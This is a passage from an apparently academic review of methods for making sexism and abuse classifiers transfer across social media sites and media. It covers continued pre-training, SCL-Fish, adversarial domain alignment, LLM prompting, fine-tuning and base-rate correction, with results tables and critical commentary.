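Kirk and colleagues trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with and without this extra stage. The scores are macro F1 on EDOS:

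| Model | Continued pre-training | Sexist or not | Four types of sexism | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | No | 0.762 | 0.553 | 0.294 |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 0.780 | 0.537 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa | No | 0.824 | 0.479 | 0.152 |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 0.824 | 0.593 | 0.317 |

DistilBERT improved by 0.018 on the yes-or-no task but got slightly worse at distinguishing four types. DeBERTa's reported score on the yes-or-no task is 0.8235 both with and without continued pre-training. An exact match is surprising for two separately trained models and may be a misprint, so it is not good evidence that continued pre-training has no effect until someone checks the original results.

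DeBERTa's large gains on the other tasks are also hard to interpret. Without continued pre-training, it did worse than the much smaller DistilBERT, so its training had probably gone badly. Only 3,398 sexist posts were available for those tasks. The extra pre-training may have prevented a failure that different settings would also have prevented.

Among the best EDOS systems, the extra stage made little visible difference on the yes-or-no task. The third-placed team scored 0.8740 without it, only 0.0006 below the winners, who used it. The two systems also differ in other ways, but the extra stage wasn't essential to a high score.

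None of these results measures transfer, because the unlabelled, training and test posts all came from Reddit and Gab. A direct test would compare models trained on labelled tweets, with and without extra pre-training on Reddit.

In a study of abusive language, Khondaker and colleagues tested HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on about 1.5 million messages from banned Reddit communities. Its labelled training data came from other sources, including Twitter. HateBERT scored 0.669 on a Reddit dataset, compared with 0.643 for an ordinary model trained on labelled posts from Twitter, Wikipedia, Facebook and YouTube. It scored lower than that model on Gab (0.504 compared with 0.591) and on average across eight datasets (0.616 compared with 0.647).

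The comparison is consistent with the idea that extra pre-training mainly helps on the site that supplied the text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Reddit text because the two models used different labelled data. Someone who wants a classifier for Reddit, Gab and Facebook would need unlabelled posts from all three for pre-training.

Those posts cost less than labels, but Facebook's would be hard to collect. Computing also costs money. *Explaining Matters* used four A100s, powerful processors designed for training AI models.

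### Training for features that several sites share

A model trained on posts from three sites can still learn rules that work on only one of them. For instance, the word "football" might help it recognise abuse in one Twitter dataset but be useless on Wikipedia. Khondaker and colleagues designed a method called SCL-Fish to discourage such rules. It needs labelled posts from several sites but none from the target site.

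Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on the posts from all sites combined. Each site's gradient describes how the error on that site's posts would change if the weights changed. If the dot product of two sites' gradients, G₁ · G₂, is positive, a small adjustment that uses one site's gradient to reduce the error there also reduces it on the other site. If the dot product is negative, the same adjustment increases the other site's error.

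The first part of the method, called Fish, favours adjustments that work on every site. In simplified form, it minimises:

average error − γ × (average dot product over all pairs of sites)

The number γ sets how strongly the method rewards agreement between sites. Computing this directly would be slow, so Fish uses an approximation:

1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Update the copy on a small batch of posts from the first site, then on a batch from the second, and so on.
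3. Move the original model's weights part of the way towards the copy's weights.

The second part is supervised contrastive learning, the "SCL" in the name. A model turns each post into a list of numbers, called its representation. This stage makes the representations of two abusive posts more similar, even if they come from different sites, and moves them away from those of harmless posts. For a post i and another post j with the same label, the error to minimise is:

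−log [exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ)]

Here z is a post's representation, the sum covers every post k in the batch except i, and τ controls how much the error depends on the most similar posts. The error is small when i is much closer to j than to the other posts.

Khondaker and colleagues trained their models on labelled data from Twitter, Wikipedia, Facebook and YouTube, then tested them on eight other datasets. The labels are for abuse, and the scores are macro F1:

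| Test data | Ordinary training | Fish alone | SCL-Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.657 |
| Gab | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.574 |
| Fox News comments | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.643 |
| Twitter and Facebook | 0.540 | 0.502 | 0.553 |
| Average of all eight datasets | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.654 |

The average gain is 0.007, which is too small to matter much in practice and smaller than the chance variation Razo and Kübler measured between random samples. The score rose by 0.014 on Reddit and fell by 0.017 on Gab.

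The Gab result is particularly uncertain because 96% of the posts in that dataset are abusive. A model that labelled every post abusive would get a macro F1 of 0.49, and the score depends heavily on how a model handles the 656 non-abusive posts.

The worst scores came from the dataset of tweets and Facebook posts, although the training data included posts from both sites. Making a model less dependent on one site can't help much if the new dataset has different topics or labelling rules. The contrastive stage could make conflicting rules harder to handle, because it groups posts by label even if their annotators meant different things by "abusive".

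SCL-Fish takes only about 1.2 times as long to train as Fish alone. The bigger difficulty is obtaining labelled data from several sites, because few sexism datasets come from outside Twitter.

### Aligning posts from two sites

Another approach uses unlabelled posts from the target site to make its representations resemble those of the source site. Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Cyberbullying detection across social media platforms via platform-aware adversarial encoding*, developed a version called XP-CB. Its main steps are:

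1. Train an encoder, which turns posts into representations, and a classifier on labelled posts from the source site.
2. Copy the encoder to make a second one for the target site.
3. Train a separate program, the discriminator, to predict which site each representation came from.
4. Adjust the target encoder so that the discriminator can no longer separate the two sites.
5. Apply the original classifier to the target site's new representations.

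Researchers call this adversarial training because steps 3 and 4 have opposite goals. Yi and Zubiaga added a penalty that keeps the target encoder's output similar to the source encoder's when both process source posts. Without this penalty, training often stalled when the two sites were very different. They also adjusted the length of the model's input text.

They tested XP-CB on Twitter, Wikipedia and Formspring, a question-and-answer site. All the scores are macro F1 for cyberbullying:

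| Source | Target | BERT | BERT with XP-CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring | Twitter | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | Twitter | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Twitter | Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Twitter | Formspring | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Formspring | Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | Formspring | 0.78 | 0.88 |

XP-CB improved every result, raising the average from 0.598 to 0.685 for BERT and from 0.625 to 0.693 for RoBERTa. BERT averaged 0.897 when trained and tested on the same site, so XP-CB recovered about 29% of the accuracy lost in transfer. Its gain was much larger than SCL-Fish's, but the datasets and baselines differ, and XP-CB used unlabelled posts from the target site.

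The scores involving Twitter remained low. Yi and Zubiaga suggest that short tweets make transfer harder, but differences in labelling are at least as likely an explanation. Their Twitter data are Talat and Hovy's tweets, with the sexist and racist ones combined as "cyberbullying". A polite remark that women can't commentate on football would count as bullying in the Twitter data but probably not in the Formspring data. Aligning the representations doesn't correct for this difference in definition.

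Aligning the sites' representations more closely can also cause errors when the sites have different base rates. In these datasets, 32% of the tweets and 8% of the Formspring posts count as bullying. If XP-CB made the two sets of representations match exactly, a classifier that was perfect on the tweets would flag 32% of the Formspring posts, although only 8% are bullying. Its precision would be at most 0.25, and its macro F1 at most about 0.62. XP-CB actually reached a macro F1 of 0.71, so the match was not exact.

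This risk would be greater for sexism on an ordinary site, where perhaps 1% of posts are sexist. A researcher could reduce the risk by first selecting target posts with roughly the same share of sexism as the source data, but estimating that share requires labels, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need them.

### Prompting a large language model

In zero-shot classification, a large language model classifies a post from written instructions, with no labelled examples. This is the closest current models come to a transfer test in the studies here, because the experiment gives them no labels from the target dataset. However, their training data may have included the published dataset.

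In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) tested several models on tweets from EXIST 2025 and on the Reddit and Gab posts in EDOS. The zero-shot prompt was one sentence asking the model to classify a text as sexist or not sexist. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on labelled posts.

| Model | Labelled training posts from the test dataset's collection? | EXIST 2025 | EDOS |
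|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.735 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, basic fine-tuning | Yes | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, improved training | Yes | 0.826 | 0.899 |
| The same system, with a debate about uncertain posts | Yes | 0.839 | 0.921 |

GPT-5.2 performed about equally well on both datasets, while Qwen's macro F1 was 0.12 lower on EDOS. The share of sexist posts probably explains only part of that difference. If Qwen mislabelled 26% of both sexist and non-sexist posts, its macro F1 would be about 0.74 on a balanced dataset and 0.70 on one where 24% of posts are sexist. Unfamiliar wording or different labelling rules would have to account for the rest of the drop to 0.62.

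The small fine-tuned model beat all the larger models without fine-tuning on both datasets. Its final score of 0.921 on EDOS is well above the 0.875 that won the original competition. The improved version combined several changes, including training on more than one dataset, giving rare classes more weight and adjusting the decision threshold, and the results don't show how much each contributed. More importantly, the system still used labels from each target dataset, so its high scores are not evidence of transfer.

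### Telling a model what counts as sexist

One advantage of a language model is that a researcher can change its instructions when the definition changes. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, compared five kinds of prompt on EXIST 2023 tweets, using eight OpenAI models. Their averages cover English and Spanish, with and without five labelled examples in the prompt:

| Prompt | Average macro F1 |
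|---|---|
| A one-line instruction | 0.661 |
| A request to reason step by step | 0.675 |
| A request to act as a trained EXIST annotator | 0.722 |
| A definition with five types of sexism | 0.728 |
| A checklist of five criteria | 0.731 |

Adding a definition raised the average by 0.067, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by only 0.014. The definition also made the results more consistent. The standard deviation across models, languages and prompts with or without examples was 0.028, compared with 0.080 for the one-line instruction.

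Alajmi and Pergola found a similar effect in the longer prompts they used for their debates. They wrote prompts for six roles, such as a psychologist and a legal expert, and added information in stages. They measured the results with ICM, an official EXIST metric. Labelling every tweet "not sexist" gets an ICM score of about −0.44. Adding the EXIST definition raised the score by 0.10 to 0.14 for every role. No other addition changed it by more than 0.04.

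Under that definition, the model should label tweets that criticise sexism as sexist. For EDOS, a researcher would have to reverse the rule. Changing one sentence takes much less work than relabelling thousands of posts, so a prompt could correct some differences in label meaning that other methods don't address. A direct test would be to give the same model each dataset's definition in turn and compare the results on both datasets.

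Written definitions don't settle every case. The debate system became worse at recognising two rare types of sexism in EDOS: supporting the mistreatment of individual women and supporting systemic discrimination. Alajmi and Pergola think the fine-tuned model had learned the annotators' conventions from examples, while the debate introduced other reasonable interpretations. Labelled examples may be necessary when annotators make distinctions that their written rules don't fully explain.

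Debates also take more computation than a single classification. With six roles, the system calls a language model nine times for each uncertain post, once for each role's opinion and once each for the discussion, summary and final judgement. The fine-tuned model handles the remaining posts alone, which keeps the total computation down.

### How much training does a language model need?

Fine-tuning can improve a language model with relatively few labels. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to prefer the annotators' majority label over the opposite one. Training on all 5,536 tweets raised its score on their EXIST test tweets from 0.724 to 0.821. Training on only 554 of them raised it to 0.800, more than three quarters of that gain.

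The quality of those labels matters. Using 665 tweets on which six annotators had split evenly lowered the score to 0.653, below that of the untrained model. But when the number of tweets was equal, choosing only those with the highest agreement was no better than choosing at random. A small target dataset should probably include cases of varying difficulty, not only disputed ones.

Tian and colleagues reduced the computation needed to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained 1.67% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would, which cut training time by 75% and storage by 98%. The resulting system scored an F1 of 0.817 for sexist tweets in EXIST 2025, compared with GPT-5.2's zero-shot score of 0.704 in Alajmi and Pergola's experiment.

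LoRA also makes it practical to keep a separate set of added weights for each site. A moderator could use one set for Reddit and another for Facebook without storing two complete models. This still requires labelled posts from each site, and a more efficient training method doesn't by itself make a tweet-trained model transfer better.

Wang and colleagues also used EDOS, but they trained separate models on each dataset. Like Alajmi and Pergola and Tian and colleagues, they did not report the most relevant result for transfer, which is how well a modern language model fine-tuned only on EXIST tweets performs on EDOS without further training. This test would be inexpensive because both datasets already exist. Researchers would have to account for the datasets' conflicting rules on posts that criticise sexism, perhaps by removing or relabelling those posts.

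### Adjusting for the base rate

Most classifiers produce a probability and label a post sexist if it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. If only the base rate changes, a researcher can correct the probabilities without retraining. Let p be the original probability, b the base rate in the training data and b′ the base rate on the new site. The corrected odds are:

p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

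Suppose a model trained on data with 24% sexist posts gives a post a 0.90 probability of being sexist, or odds of 9 to 1. On a site where 1% of posts are sexist, correcting for the lower share reduces the odds to about 0.29 to 1, a probability of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would no longer flag the post.

The correction takes little computation, but it only works if the original probabilities are accurate and sexist posts have the same wording and definition on both sites. It also requires an estimate of the share of posts on the new site that are sexist. If that share is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about ten sexist ones, and the estimate would typically fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. Correcting the probabilities can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help a model detect sexism expressed in unfamiliar slang.

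A researcher with some labelled target posts can instead choose the threshold that gives the best score on them. Results from Wang and colleagues show how much this simpler change can matter:

| Model and dataset | Untrained | Untrained, with a better threshold | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, EXIST | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, EXIST | 0.522 | 0.604 | 0.600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, EDOS | 0.626 | 0.645 | 0.689 |

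For Llama on EXIST, changing the threshold was as effective as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped only by making the model label more posts as sexist, without making it better at distinguishing them from other posts. GPT-4o and the EDOS version of Llama gained more from fine-tuning than from a new threshold. Studies that compare methods for improving transfer should also test a threshold change, because a more complicated method may help only by having the same effect.

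A model can also leave uncertain posts to human moderators. When a fine-tuned GPT-4o classified only the half of the EXIST tweets on which it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. But it was trained on the same dataset, and in earlier tests by Sen and colleagues, tweet-trained models were often confident and wrong on other datasets. Moderators should therefore check samples of confident answers too.

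### From tweets to memes and videos

Chopard and Rawlings moved from tweets to memes and videos, an even larger change than moving between text sites. They trained DistilBERT for English and BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, for Spanish, using only tweets.

The models could process only text. For memes, they received either the words extracted from the image or a description of the image written by Gemma 3, a model that can process pictures. For videos, they received a transcript. The scores below are F1 for the sexist class, not macro F1:

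| Test material | Text given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | The tweet | 0.765 |
| Memes | Words in the image | 0.624 |
| Memes | Gemma 3's description | 0.644 |
| Videos | Transcript | 0.689 |

The meme results are less encouraging than Chopard and Rawlings suggest. Labelling every meme sexist would give an F1 of 0.682, higher than either version of their model scored. Both versions beat this baseline on ICM, which also counts mistakes on non-sexist memes, so they had learned something useful, but they were far from reliable.

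Fewer than half of the videos were sexist, so labelling every video sexist would give an F1 of at most 0.667. The model's F1 of 0.689 is only slightly higher. Its normalised ICM, where 1 is a perfect score, was 0.54 on videos and 0.76 on tweets.

The EXIST organisers used the same broad definition for all three media, so a change in definition is less likely to explain this drop than one between EXIST and EDOS. The wording differed between media, and the models also lost information from the pictures and voices. Adding descriptions of the memes recovered a little of that information and raised F1 by 0.020 without new labels, but a description can leave out the detail that makes an image sexist.
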